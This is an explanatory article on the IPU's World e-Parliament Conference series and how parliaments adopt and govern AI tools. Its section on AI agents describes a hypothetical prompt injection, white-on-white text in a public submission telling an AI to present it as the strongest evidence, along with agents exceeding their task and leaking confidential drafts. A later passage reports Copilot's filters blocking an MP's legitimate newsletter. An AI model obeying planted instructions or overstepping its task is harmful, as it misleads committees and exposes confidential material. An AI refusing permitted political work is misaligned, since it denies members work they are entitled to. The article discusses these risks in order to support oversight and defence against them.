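# The World e-Parliament Conference and artificial intelligence in legislatures

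## The conference series and its 2026 edition

The World e-Parliament Conference, which began in 2007, is an international meeting about the use of digital technology in legislatures. Members of parliament attend it alongside parliamentary officials and IT staff. The tenth edition took place at the European Parliament in Brussels on 17 and 18 November 2026. Its official theme was digital transformation, but the opening keynote and several later sessions were about artificial intelligence (AI).

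The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, organises the series. Two parliamentarians, Frédéric Passy and William Randal Cremer, created the IPU in 1889. According to its *About us*, it started as a small group that hoped to promote peace through dialogue between legislators. It now has 184 member parliaments and 15 associate members. The newest member is the parliament of Naoero, the Pacific island state long known in English as Nauru. The IPU's British group reported that the parliament joined at an assembly in Arusha, Tanzania (BGIPU, 2026). The IPU counts 189 national parliaments in the world, so nearly all of them are members.

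Delegates compare experience and adopt an outcome document at the end, but neither the IPU nor its conference can bind a parliament. The IPU's concept note for Brussels, *World e-Parliament Conference 2026* (2026), gives the aims as exchanging knowledge, building networks, offering strategic guidance and letting parliaments present what they have made. Any influence the event has therefore comes from parliaments copying one another. A parliament that needs a new system for drafting bills, for example, can adopt one that a comparable parliament has already tried and avoid the cost and risk of working the problem out alone.

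Between conferences, the Centre for Innovation in Parliament, an IPU unit, does much of this work. It convenes the technical experts who lead work on AI in their own parliaments, and together they write guidelines on governing and using AI. The IPU's web page *Artificial intelligence* also includes case studies that parliaments developed for themselves and then shared.

### Earlier editions

The United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, the IPU and the Association of Secretaries General of Parliaments held the first conference in Geneva in October 2007. (A secretary general, or clerk in some countries, is a parliament's most senior official.) The three organisers worked through a joint body, the Global Centre for ICT (information and communication technology) in Parliament. The centre's record, *World e-Parliament Conference 2007 and related meetings*, lists librarians, researchers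 and legislative officials among the delegates, as well as members of parliament and ICT directors, and later conferences have kept that mix.

Attendance grew quickly at first, from about 250 participants in Geneva to more than 300 in Brussels a year later and more than 400 in Washington in 2009, according to the *World e-Parliament Report 2010* (2010).

| Edition | Date | Place | Parliaments or delegations |
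|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9–12 October 2007, with related meetings | Geneva | 70 delegations |
| 2nd | 2008 | European Parliament, Brussels | 80 delegations |
| 3rd | 3–5 November 2009 | US House of Representatives, Washington | over 90 delegations |
| 4th | 21–22 October 2010 | Pan-African Parliament, Midrand, South Africa | – |
| 5th | 13–15 September 2012 | Chamber of Deputies, Rome | – |
| 6th | 2014 | Seoul | – |
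| 7th | 2016 | Valparaíso, Chile | – |
| 8th | 2018 | Geneva | – |
| 9th | June 2021 | online | 119 national parliaments |
| 10th | 17–18 November 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | – |

In 2009 the IPU still called the conference an annual forum. After 2010 it met every second year, and the pandemic pushed the ninth edition online. The Centre for Innovation in Parliament ran that edition over three days, with 650 participants, according to the IPU (2021). The next edition, in Brussels, came five years later, the longest gap in the series. The Brussels Times headline *EU Parliament to host landmark e-parliament conference after 18-year hiatus* (2026) could mislead, because the eighteen years are the time since the European Parliament last hosted the conference, in 2008. The conference continued elsewhere in the meantime.

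AI was one of the conference's main themes by 2021. IFLA (2021), the international library federation, whose parliamentary section organised a panel that year, lists it last of five, after digital parliaments, infrastructure, data and support for members. It is unclear how much the 2018 edition covered AI, if at all, so the topic may have been on the programme before 2021.

AI also meant something different to most delegates in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Brussels conference is the first in the series since chatbots came into general use.

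*Generative AI* produces text, images or sound on request. For example, a clerk can paste a long committee report into a chatbot and get a summary in seconds. The chatbot has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it uses those patterns to build its answer piece by piece, so the answer reads fluently even when it is wrong.

*Agentic AI* carries out a task over several steps with little human direction. Suppose a legal adviser wants to know how a bill would change existing law. An agent might search the statute database, open the acts that the bill amends, line up the clauses, find that one act is missing, search again, and then write its comparison. Such a system is usually built on a generative model, but it also has access to other software and works in a loop, where the result of one step determines the next. This makes its work harder to check than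 a summary, which a clerk can compare with the original report. The adviser may never see that the agent opened an outdated version of an act at the second step.

### The Brussels edition

The IPU and the European Parliament organised the tenth edition together. The European Parliament worked through two of its directorates-general, DG ITEC, which handles technology, and DG EXPO, which handles external policy. Three other bodies cooperated: the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA) and the European Centre for Parliamentary Research and Documentation, a network through which parliamentary research services share information. The two hosts also signed a new memorandum of understanding with each other in November 2026, the IPU (2026) announced.

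The IPU's Secretary General, Filip (2026), sent invitations to the heads of the national IPU groups on 26 August and asked for registrations by 16 October. A parliament with one chamber could send up to four people and a parliament with two chambers up to five, typically a mixture of members and staff. Filip urged parliaments to include both women and men. The organisers could also agree to invite parliaments outside the IPU, civil society groups and international organisations. If all 189 national parliaments (107 with one chamber and 82 with two) had filled their places, their delegations would have totalled 838 people. No attendance figures are available.

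Tunisia's Assembly of the Representatives of the People announced in advance that it would take part to learn from foreign experience in modernising legislative work, according to La Presse's *L'ARP participera à la Conférence mondiale de Bruxelles* (2026). Its list of expected topics included AI in the legislative process, cybersecurity, data protection and disinformation.

The only available programme is a preliminary version that the IPU issued under the same title as the concept note (2026). It lists what the organisers scheduled, and they may have changed some of it before the conference.

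The 2026 conference starts on the afternoon of Monday 16 November with three sessions for chief information officers, IT managers and other senior technical staff to share experience. The first covers digital workflows for legislation, from drafting systems to electronic signatures and voting. The second covers real-time public access to proceedings, and the third covers cloud computing and data management. None of the session descriptions mentions AI, although the first session is titled "From paperless to intelligent parliaments". This is a little surprising, because these staff would have to install and maintain any AI their parliament adopts.

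The IPU sorted most sessions on the two main days into three tracks. "Parliamentarians in a digital society" covered the changing work of members, including disinformation and online abuse. "Strategic leadership" was for those who plan a parliament's digital development, and the third track covered technology and its implementation. According to SigmaLive's *Στις Βρυξέλλες η Παγκόσμια Διάσκεψη Ηλεκτρ. Κοινοβουλίων μετά από 18 χρόνια* (2026), the European Parliament's press announcement used a different division, in which the third area was cooperation between parliaments, partly to build their abilities in AI and give them more say in international rules for digital technology.

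The conference had four plenary keynotes, numbered 1, 2, 4 and 5, in the Hemicycle, the European Parliament's debating chamber. Keynote 1 was about what AI means for parliaments and for democracy. Keynote 2 was about moving from "digital maturity", meaning how far a parliament has got with its technology, to digital sovereignty, meaning its control over its own data, infrastructure and suppliers. The session was also the launch of the *World e-Parliament Report 2026*, the IPU's survey of technology in parliaments. Keynote 4, on the second afternoon, was about spreading the benefits of AI while protecting people from its harms, especially children and workers. It was followed by Keynote 5, the closing keynote, on "reinventing parliament". The last half hour before the closing ceremony was for conclusions and the outcome document.

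### How far the conference was about AI

The IPU lists the Brussels conference among the events on its AI page, but most sessions on the programme are about other subjects. Excluding the staff day and the ceremonies, there are sixteen sessions, made up of four keynotes and twelve smaller discussions, most of which ran two at a time. Four of the sixteen are about AI, and the descriptions of two more mention it.

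| Session | Time | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keynote 1: What does AI mean for parliaments and for democracy? | 17 November, 09:30–11:00 | main subject |
| Session 6: Implementing AI in practice | 17 November, 16:30–18:00 | main subject |
| Session 8: Building a smart parliament for better parliamentary services | 18 November, 09:30–10:30 | mention of AI-powered assistants |
| Session 9: Developing AI literacy for members and staff | 18 November, 11:00–12:00 | main subject |
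| Session 10: Digital accelerators for developing parliaments | 18 November, 11:00–12:00 | mention of foundations for AI |
| Keynote 4: Harnessing AI promises while ensuring it serves peoples | 18 November, 14:00–15:00 | main subject |

A quarter of the sessions, or five of the eighteen hours, are about AI. Ten of the sixteen session descriptions do not mention it. On these figures, calling the conference "centred on AI" is too strong.

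Still, AI would have seemed more prominent to delegates than the raw count suggests. Two of the four keynotes were on AI, and nothing else was scheduled against them. The four AI sessions did not overlap, so a delegate could have attended them all, which would have taken up 43 per cent of the eleven and a half hours of sessions one person could attend. Adding Session 8 brings the share to just over half. A delegate with no interest in AI could have attended just the two keynotes and skipped the other AI sessions. AI was also the largest specific topic on the programme, followed by digital sovereignty, which came up in three sessions.

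Session titles and descriptions are a crude measure of how much the conference discussed AI, because speakers very likely also raised it in sessions whose descriptions do not mention it. Session 2 was about disinformation, and Session 5 was about digital violence against members of parliament, including the circulation of intimate images without consent. Neither description refers to AI, but AI-made fakes are now part of both problems, and the concept note had listed deepfakes (convincing fabricated images, video or audio of real people) alongside disinformation as possible themes.

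In the concept note, the IPU also suggested a technology-track theme that never became a session, "AI governance you can run tomorrow", to cover bias, transparency, cost, accountability and the terms on which parliaments buy AI. AI literacy, another suggested theme, got an hour of its own. Governance may have come up in Session 6, whose stated subject was the real-world use of AI in legislative work, from transcription and translation to drafting and agentic AI, but no session in Brussels had a title about writing an AI policy.

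Few accounts exist of what people said there. In *World e-Parliament Conference*, the Italian news agency Aise summarises a speech that Anna Ascani, a vice-president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies, gave on 18 November. Ascani warned that a few companies in a few countries hold most of the data, computing power and talent that shape AI, and called for strong universities and public research so that knowledge does not stay inside private laboratories. On work, Ascani argued that a person must be responsible for the decision whenever someone's rights are at stake. The speech also covered schools, deepfakes, women's equal access to technology and bias in the sources that AI draws on. These subjects resemble the description of Keynote 4, held the same day, but Aise does not name the session. Nearly all of the summary concerns AI in society at large rather than in parliaments.

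A year earlier, the IPU had held a conference wholly about AI that was not part of the World e-Parliament series. About 200 members of parliament, staff and experts met in Kuala Lumpur from 28 to 30 November 2025 for "The Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future of Responsible AI". BGIPU's *At joint IPU/CPA/UNDP Conference in Malaysia global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025) lists the IPU, the Malaysian parliament, the CPA and UNDP as the organisers. Three of them also had a part in Brussels, where the session on AI literacy started from a Kuala Lumpur recommendation on continuous training in AI.

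## AI tools used in parliamentary work

### How many parliaments use AI

The *World e-Parliament Report 2026*, which the IPU launched in Brussels, is the widest survey of AI in parliaments. The IPU says it covers 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries, plus two supranational parliaments.

In May 2026, while the report was still in preparation, the IPU gave an early result that some 88 per cent of parliaments reported using AI. The figure appears in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the IPU's summary of a meeting in Rome where senior officials from 23 parliaments discussed their AI projects. The IPU did not break the figure down by type of tool, and the final figure may differ. The political scientist Rey (2026) reviewed the finished report in *Governance, Data, Technology* and cited its finding that 83 per cent of parliaments use cloud services, but gave no figure for AI.

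The 29 per cent in the IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2024* (2024) is the share of respondents who said AI was becoming more widely adopted in their parliament, mainly for transcription, translation and cybersecurity. A parliament that had used the same speech-recognition system for years could reasonably have said no, so the figure measures something different from the later 88 per cent. The IPU collected the answers between October 2023 and January 2024 from 115 parliaments and chambers in 86 countries and two supranational parliaments. AI use has almost certainly grown a great deal since then, but comparing the two figures cannot show that it tripled.

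The 88 per cent also depends on what counts as use. Respondents to the IPU's *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025) could answer yes, no or don't know for each of three things: use by the institution, ad hoc use by members and ad hoc use by staff. The IPU's Rome summary does not explain how these answers became one percentage. If any yes was enough, a parliament that transcribes every sitting with AI counts the same as one where a single researcher sometimes asks a chatbot for a summary. The other 12 per cent would then be parliaments where nobody had used a chatbot by early 2026, which is hard to believe. Some of the noes may only mean that the person filling in the form didn't know. That person often works in the IT department, which may not see the AI tools that people use without approval (shadow AI).

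A more informative question on the form listed 19 kinds of AI tool, from bill drafting to HR, and respondents marked each as in production, a pilot project or not in use. Even this question did not require them to report how often people used a tool, how accurate it was or whether it saved time.

Participation was voluntary. Chungong (2025), then the IPU's Secretary General, wrote to parliaments in December 2025 asking them to reply by mid-February. The form had 77 questions and took an estimated five to ten hours, which a parliament with a large IT department can spare more easily. The 89 countries are fewer than half of the 189 that have a national parliament. Suppose that 88 per cent of the 89, or about 78, use AI. The worldwide share would then be 41 per cent if none of the other 100 did, and 94 per cent if all of them did. The true share is probably towards the top of that range, because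 it takes little to count as a user.

The answers were also self-reported, and parliaments had some reason to rate themselves generously because the IPU uses those answers to compare them in its Digital Maturity Index. They were more modest at the Kuala Lumpur conference in November 2025. In a poll there on parliaments' progress with AI, no participant claimed to have reached an advanced stage, according to the IPU's *From vision to action* (2026).

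### Transcription

Transcription is the easiest to follow from start to finish of the AI uses that the IPU listed for Session 6 in Brussels. Most parliaments publish a verbatim report of what members say, known in many Commonwealth countries as Hansard, which is slow to produce by hand.

Transcription starts with an audio feed from the chamber. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text, another step adds the speakers' names, and an editor corrects the draft before it goes to the publishing system. The IPU has published several "use cases" for this, which are plans for how a system should work, not reports of how one performed. In a use case for an automated Hansard, the IPU asks for high-quality audio, a speech model adjusted to legislative language, and earlier manual transcripts to improve the model.

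The software is least accurate on speech unlike its training data. In another use case, the IPU lists dialects and new terms as likely problems, giving "COVID-19" as an example. The term came up constantly during the pandemic but would not appear in training data drawn from older debates.

*AI transcription in parliaments* (2025), the IPU's guide for small and medium-sized parliaments, recommends readily available tools. Identifying the speaker can be harder than transcribing the words. The guide (also circulated as the *Quick Guide to AI transcription*) describes how staff in Canada and Estonia note each speaker's name and the time during the sitting, then match these notes to the transcript. This is the most accurate method, but it needs dedicated staff, who can also make mistakes. A parliament can instead train a system on voice samples from all its members.

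Engineers usually measure transcription accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

At 150 words a minute, an hour of debate contains 9,000 words, so an error rate of 5 per cent would leave about 450 errors for the editor to find. The error rate counts a missing "um" the same as a missing "not", although leaving out "not" reverses what a member said. The IPU suggests measuring how much time staff save in producing each segment and the whole report. This is closer to what a parliament wants to know, but careless editing also saves time, so a parliament needs to check accuracy too.

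Canada offers a useful case because it compared its hopes with its results. ParlAmericas (2026), a network of parliaments in the Americas, hosts slides from April 2026 that set out what Canada expected from its proof of concept and what it found in regular use:

| Expected | Found in practice |
|---|---|
| Faster transcripts | Performance varies by context |
| Less manual work | Human editing still necessary |
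| A simpler workflow | Problems connecting it to other systems |
| Consistent gains across products | Differences between debates and committees |

The comparison includes no figures, so it cannot establish how much time the system saves, or whether it saves any once editing is included. It does show that a successful trial was a poor guide to daily work.

Some of the difficulty comes from Canada's two official languages. Members mix English and French, and spoken French differs from written French. For example, a member may say "je sais pas" where the written form is "je ne sais pas". Even if the software transcribes the spoken form correctly, an editor may have to change it for the official record, so a transcript with few errors could still need a lot of editing. Canada also lists running the system on its own premises as an advantage, partly because the audio includes closed meetings.

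Parliaments that want more reliable figures need to plan how to collect them. Davies (2026), drawing on the UK Parliament's AI projects, recommends that the people involved agree on a simple evaluation plan. Otherwise, Davies warns, they may give different accounts of the same project.

Small parliaments are strongly interested in AI transcription. Representatives of 41 parliaments joined a webinar in September 2025 where Barbados, Fiji and Chile's Chamber of Deputies presented their experience, according to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments* (2025). A rough machine transcript may help small parliaments more than it helps Canada, since a parliament with very few transcribers may otherwise publish its record late or not at all.

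### Translation

Translation systems turn transcripts or live speech into text in another language. India's parliament is using AI to make its proceedings accessible in all 22 languages listed in the country's constitution, according to the IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 26*. Few parliaments could pay for human translation into that many languages.

Checking translations is also harder at that scale. Someone who reads both languages has to compare the versions, and such people may be scarce for some language pairs. When the system works from an automatic transcript, the transcript's mistakes carry over into the translations. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the wrong number can appear in every translation, and each one will still read well. In a use case for live multilingual transcription, the IPU proposes measuring accuracy separately for each language. A good average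 could otherwise hide very poor results in a language with little training data.

### Search, analysis and drafting

Search tools help people find what they need in decades of bills, speeches and reports. Much of the work happens before anyone searches, when a system sorts documents into categories. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) reports that Italy's Chamber of Deputies uses AI to categorise reports of plenary sessions and that the European Parliament uses it to assign labels from a fixed list. Users can recognise an irrelevant result by opening it. A mislabelled document is a worse problem because it never appears in the results, and users have no reason to suspect that it exists.

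Analysis tools group texts by content. WFD reports that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses AI to interpret and group amendments and to categorise citizens' comments on bills. If members propose 600 amendments to a bill, staff can start with groups that seem to deal with the same clause instead of reading the amendments in the order they arrived. They still have to read the amendments in each group, because two that differ by one word may have opposite effects, and software that groups texts by similarity may well put them together. When software categorises public comments, an unusual but important objection may disappear into a large category. A count of comments also reflects only the views of the people who wrote in, however well the software sorts them.

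AI drafting tools can check legal text or write it. Italy's Senate uses AI to check that texts follow its drafting rules, according to WFD. A drafter can review each possible breach that such a tool flags. A tool that writes a clause from a member's instructions is harder to supervise, because the clause may follow every rule and still fail to do what the member wanted, for example by changing a definition that other laws rely on. A legal drafter has to work through those effects, which can take as long as writing the clause. The IPU's survey has separate entries for help with drafting bills and with drafting amendments, but a respondent could probably have ticked either one for a rule checker or for a tool that writes law.

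### AI agents

Some parliaments are trying out agentic AI, which can produce a finished document or take an action, such as changing a database. Participants at the Rome meeting shared examples from their own institutions, but the IPU's summary does not name the parliaments or give results.

The officials in Rome identified three risks. The first is *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Parliaments seem unusually exposed to this because they invite documents from the public. A lobbyist could send a committee a submission with a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to present the submission as the strongest evidence. A human reader wouldn't see the line, but an agent preparing the committee's briefing might follow it. The second risk is that an agent uses its tools for more than its task requires, such as by sending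 invitations when a clerk only asked it to find a date for a hearing. The third is that an agent reveals information it came across while working, such as a passage from a confidential draft.

Checking the finished product would miss many of these problems, so participants in Rome wanted people to review an agent's work at critical points along the way. They also wanted parliaments to decide who would do this before using agents.

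### Assistants for members and the public

Estonia's parliament already uses an AI assistant of the kind that was on the programme for Session 8 in Brussels. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Estonian Parliament trains MPs and staff in using AI tools*, the internal tool uses several OpenAI models and can search the legislative database and the official gazette, where the country publishes its laws.

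The European Parliament was planning a larger service. In July, de la Serna (2026) reported in *Bruselas institucionaliza el uso de la IA en el Parlamento* that the Parliament would launch a platform giving its members several AI models for their legislative work. It is unclear whether the platform was running by November.

In Rome, several parliaments described members buying AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract the institution had agreed. Approved tools also carry risks. An AI assistant built into office software may be able to read everything its user can, including unpublished committee papers. If a member asks it for a speech on the same subject, it could include a passage from those papers, and the member could unknowingly break parliament's rules. The officials in Rome suggested labelling sensitive documents so that the assistant ignores them, but this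 only works if staff do it consistently.

WFD reports that Italy's Senate uses AI to let the public ask about bills in ordinary language. A wrong answer may do more harm in this tool than in one for staff, because a citizen who is wrongly told that a bill has passed may have no reason to doubt it, while a clerk will probably notice the mistake.

### Answering from a parliament's own records

Suppose someone asks a general chatbot where a fisheries bill stands. Its answer may be based on news articles that are now months old or, if its training data doesn't cover the bill, may describe what usually happens to bills. If the chatbot can search the web, it might find a press release from before the last vote. It may also misinterpret the parliament's own terms, such as "in committee", which can mean that a committee is studying a bill or that the whole chamber is going through it clause by clause.

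A system connected to a parliament's database can look up a bill's entry and state which committee has the bill and what last happened to it. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation* because the software first retrieves relevant records, then has a language model write an answer based on them. It works best with structured data, in which the stage, committee and date each have their own field, so the software does not have to extract them from a page of minutes.

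The National Assembly of Mauritius set rules for AI before building a generative AI portal that runs on its own structured data, according to Rey's *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (2026). The IPU's *Towards the intelligent parliament* (2026) says that the assembly began by asking what it needed before the technology arrived. Neither account gives an error rate for the portal.

Rey sees the portal as close to what POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that works with legislatures on technology, calls "institutional AI". Under this approach, a parliament not only connects AI to the right database but also uses one shared design for all its AI tools, instead of leaving each office to choose its own, and decides in advance which tasks stay with people. Voting, signing and authenticating the official record always stay with people, while AI can help more with drafting or monitoring the government,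 depending on the stakes.

According to Rey, Mauritius and POPVOX Foundation arrived at similar designs without knowing of each other, which may mean that few other designs would work. Estonia's assistant also consults official records, which gives that idea some support. But retrieval-augmented generation is also standard in business software, so it is not very surprising that several parliaments use it. POPVOX Foundation publishes Rey's newsletter, so Rey's assessment of the concept is not independent.

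Such a system can still give wrong answers. If a clerk has not yet entered yesterday's vote, the answer will be out of date, and people may trust it more because it comes from parliament. The language model can also misread a correct record. A parliament that owns its records may still depend on an outside provider for the model. One parliament represented in Rome had recently had to find and test a replacement at short notice because its provider had switched a model off.

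No account is available of what parliaments showed in Sessions 6 and 8. Rey reports one disagreement in Brussels that bears on portals like the one in Mauritius. The IPU's 2026 report recommends that parliaments address governance first, then data, then technology. Unathi Thosago, the chief information officer of South Africa's parliament, argued for working on all three together so that none falls behind. Rey finds this more sensible for AI, because AI can help organise the data, for example by digitising old records or labelling bills and debates consistently. Staff would have to check those labels, since mistakes would appear in the portal's answers.

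## Rules for parliaments' own use of AI

In *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* (2024), Palmirani, Bresciani and two other legal scholars at the University of Bologna mapped the uses of AI in parliaments worldwide and found that most only assist people. They still urged parliaments to act promptly, because AI in the legislative process could infringe constitutional principles.

An AI tool that only assists can still affect a decision. If an AI summary of submissions to a committee leaves out a rare objection, members may pass the bill without hearing it. The summary could also be biased, for example by giving more space to polished submissions from lobby groups than to letters from citizens. Staff would notice these problems only if they checked the original submissions.

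### Leaks, suppliers and responsibility

The UK Parliament has been testing Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, but paused the full rollout because of how Copilot uses document-sharing links. Davies (2026), the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, describes the problem in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*. For example, someone may have shared a draft committee report years ago through a link that worked for all staff. Few people would have come across it, but an assistant that searches everything its user can open might. Staff are now checking old permissions so that Copilot does not bring up privileged material. Davies does not report an actual leak. Parliament still aims to have 1,000 active users by April 2027.

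Copilot also blocked an MP from writing a newsletter. Its safety filters stop requests that look like political advocacy or attempts to influence an election, which may suit most of Microsoft's customers but makes little sense for politicians. Parliament's digital staff and Microsoft are looking into the problem. A parliament that buys a general product therefore depends on the supplier's view of acceptable use, as well as the supplier's prices and reliability.

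Responsibility for approving AI tools is also unclear. Davies warns that a tool could reach approval by any of four routes: as an AI project, through a savings programme, through the normal digital work streams, or as something staff build themselves. Several boards and committees oversee these routes, so the same tool could face different checks depending on its route.

### Shadow AI and the Rome meeting

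Officials from 23 parliaments met in Rome in May 2026 and found that AI use was growing faster than the rules for it, and that much of that use was undeclared. This undeclared use, or "shadow AI", can leak data unintentionally. Members and staff who paste a parliament's documents into a free public chatbot may be giving the supplier material to train its models, according to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026).

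The officials thought that bans rarely work, because people turn to unapproved tools when the approved ones do not meet their needs. One parliament instead built a library of application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or services from another. The IPU reports that staff can connect their own AI tools to this library, so that they work through systems the parliament has tested.

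Providing better tools is sensible, but it can't remove all the demand for shadow AI. Some people may prefer an unapproved chatbot because it lets them do something the rules forbid, such as summarising a confidential draft. A parliament therefore still needs a few firm prohibitions.

One senate, apparently France's, combines the two. Its charter gives staff a right to experiment if they notify the administration first and follow the rules, according to slides from ASGP (2026), the association of parliaments' secretaries general. Users must understand and verify the results, and may not enter sensitive data into a tool that cannot protect it. The senate also keeps a directory, with ten entries so far, of tasks for which it provides AI tools.

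In Rome, officials from several parliaments said a lack of capacity was holding them back more than a lack of money. Few parliaments have created AI posts, so most staff who manage AI do it on top of another job. The IPU lists five functions that each need a named owner. The last column of the table is illustrative.

| Function | Responsibility | Example: a transcription system |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | Strategic authority over AI | Approves the purchase |
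| Coordinator | Coordination across the parliament | Stops two offices from buying rival systems |
| Product owner | One particular AI system | Gets the supplier to fix faults |
| Enabler | Conditions that help front-line staff | Arranges training and time to learn |
| User | Day-to-day use | Corrects the transcripts |

Existing staff can take on these roles. In a small parliament, one person might hold three of them, but that person may then both choose a system and judge whether it works.

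The officials in Rome also wanted named people to be responsible for the data's quality, its origin and who can see it. They saw the largest gap in uncategorised material, such as emails and working documents. AI office assistants such as Copilot draw on this material, which is why the UK's old sharing links matter so much.

The IPU's main recommendation from Rome was that the whole institution govern AI, with real authority from senior leaders. A month earlier, Alnuaimi (2026), secretary general of the United Arab Emirates' Federal National Council, had made a similar case in *Institutional Architecture for AI in Parliamentary Work*, calling the view of AI as a set of useful tools incomplete.

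### The Guidelines and the Maturity Framework

The IPU published *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* in December 2024. They advise parliaments to start with small pilot projects, choose uses with clear benefits and manageable risks, and keep strong human oversight, according to BGIPU's *New IPU tools to harness the potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They also recommend transparency, training and consultation.

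The IPU published a second tool at the Kuala Lumpur conference in November 2025 to help parliaments assess their progress. *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments* (Williamson, 2025) sets out six levels, from 0 to 5, in four areas. Governance covers rules and oversight, technical capability covers systems and data, and organisational capability covers leadership, skills and culture. Democratic impact covers AI's effects on a parliament's work and its relationship with citizens.

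| Level | Governance | Democratic impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Ad hoc | No policies | Not considered |
| 1: Initial | Basic structure and first policies | Basic democratic values considered |
| 2: Emerging | Full ethical framework and systematic risk management | Controlled improvements to administration |
| 3: Implementation | Enforcement and transparent reporting | Better support for legislation and public engagement |
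| 4: Integration | Real-time monitoring and rules that adapt | Better decisions and a more effective institution |
| 5: Leadership | Rules that anticipate change, and a role in setting global standards | Democratic innovation and global influence |

A parliament can be at Level 4 in technical capability and Level 2 in governance. It can also use AI widely and still be at Level 0 if all of that use is informal.

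At an IPU webinar in February 2026 with more than 180 participants, about a third of those who answered a poll put their parliament at Level 0, a third at Level 1 and a third at Level 2. Several colleagues may have voted for the same parliament, so the poll does not show what share of parliaments is at each level. The IPU thinks that even the most advanced parliaments are typically between Levels 2 and 3. If so, few if any parliaments have reached Levels 4 and 5, and the descriptions of those levels are partly guesses. Level 5, for example, includes "autonomous systems", which a parliament might have good reasons never to adopt. The IPU does not expect every parliament to reach the highest level.

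The Spanish Senate shows how the framework works in practice. It had automated transcription since 2020, bought its own hardware to run AI and written internal guidelines. Its IT team then assessed the Senate in all four areas, according to the IPU's *New insights into AI maturity in the Senate of Spain* (2026):

- **Technical capability** was the strongest area.
- **Organisational capability** was promising. Training had begun and some staff were promoting AI among their colleagues, but nobody had a dedicated oversight role.
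- **Governance** lagged behind, especially in managing risk.
- **Democratic impact** was the weakest. The Senate had not systematically assessed whether AI could improve citizens' access to parliamentary information, and it had no way to monitor risks to democracy.

The IT team gave its highest score to its own area, so an outside assessor might have produced a different profile. The result was also useful to the team, because it helped persuade senior managers that AI was more than an IT project, according to Manuel Pereira, the Senate's IT director. Still, the assessment found specific gaps that the Senate's guidelines had missed, including a lack of measurable indicators. The Senate has since been working on usage indicators, channels for reporting incidents and a public inventory of its AI systems.

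On 16 February 2026 the Senate's governing board adopted binding rules on AI for senators, staff and anyone else who works for the Senate. The topics covered include risk, human supervision, purchasing and responsibility, according to a database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes. It is unclear whether the self-assessment prompted the rules.

The Dutch Senate had the opposite surprise when it used the framework, and found that it had done more than it thought.

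Bahrain's Council of Representatives obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It was one of the first legislative bodies to do so, according to the IPU's *Innovation Tracker Issue 25*. Certification goes further than self-assessment because an outside auditor checks whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. It does not guarantee that any particular summary or translation is correct.

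### Governance, data or technology first

The *World e-Parliament Report 2026* puts governance before data and data before technology, an order that Unathi Thosago of South Africa's parliament disputed in Brussels. Rey explains that governance here means a multi-year digital plan, a group to oversee it and clear responsibilities. For AI, the report adds a policy on permitted uses, a person to review the output, and records of how people use the tools. The data stage involves connecting scattered systems, labelling records consistently and storing them in one place.

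The best argument for this order is that some mistakes are hard to undo. A parliament cannot take back a confidential document once the wrong people have read it, and it may struggle to withdraw a tool that staff rely on. The UK Parliament discovered its problem with old permissions late in its Copilot trial, and earlier work on its data might have prevented the delay. Poor data also limits what any tool can do. PSA Parliaments, a group within the UK's Political Studies Association, argues that AI output will be unreliable or biased unless a legislature knows what data it holds and its systems can share it. Indonesia's House of Representatives, like Mauritius, put governance in place before deploying AI.

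Thosago's alternative was to work on all three together in an "agile" way, which usually means short cycles with frequent adjustments. There is also a good case for this, because rules that a parliament writes before it has used a tool are partly guesses. Few people would have anticipated a filter that stops MPs from writing about politics. In most parliaments it is also too late to put governance first, because people already use AI. Even the Spanish Senate, which the IPU presents as having worked in sequence, began automating transcription years before it wrote guidelines based on the IPU's.

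Rey's point that AI can help prepare the data is also an argument against a strict order, because a parliament that waited for perfect data would give up a tool that could have improved the data. Rey also finds the report inconsistent about what has to wait. In some places the order applies mainly to advanced technology such as AI, and in others to new technology in general. If it applies to new technology in general, a parliament might have to finish organising its records before it could replace an old voting system.

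Much of the disagreement disappears if a parliament applies the order to each project separately. To label debates from the 1950s, it needs someone to check the labels and a rule about correcting them, but not a complete AI policy. The debates are already public, so there is little to leak. The officials in Rome similarly recommended starting with one limited set of data for one purpose and getting the controls right before moving on. This works less well for an assistant like Copilot, which can reach most of a parliament's documents from the first day, so the case for governance first is much stronger for such tools.

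### Human review and accountability

Most rules for AI in parliaments require a person to check the output, but they do not ensure that the person checks it well. A clerk who has four hours to approve 200 summaries can spend 72 seconds on each. In an article on EU technology law, Verfassungsblog (2025) warned that such rules may provide only the appearance of oversight. The problem could get worse over time. The officials in Rome worried that AI is taking over the tasks through which junior staff used to learn procedure, and those staff will later have to review AI output themselves.

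Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded declaration on every institutional document to show readers how far AI was involved. According to Rey, nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source, however good it is. This gives staff a strong reason to take part in the work, but also a reason to change a few words and declare less automation. The Chamber has a Commission on AI and Data-Processing Policies, named in the byline of *From Valparaíso to Latin America* (Carmona Aguirre and Sanchez Rivera, 2025), but it is unclear whether anyone verifies the declarations.

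Mark Egge, a speaker at a meeting of US state legislatures in July 2026, argued that the amount of review should depend on the stakes. Rey takes this to mean that fewer decisions would need a human check as AI systems build up a good record, though Egge had not yet confirmed that reading. Reviewers could then concentrate on the work where mistakes matter most. But the stakes may only become clear later, for example when a court consults the transcript of a routine committee meeting to find out what legislators meant by a clause.

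POPVOX Foundation's institutional AI permanently reserves a few acts, such as voting, for people. This is the easiest of the three approaches to enforce because it does not depend on an honest label or a correct estimate of the stakes. But it protects only the final act, so a member can still vote in person after reading only a misleading AI summary.

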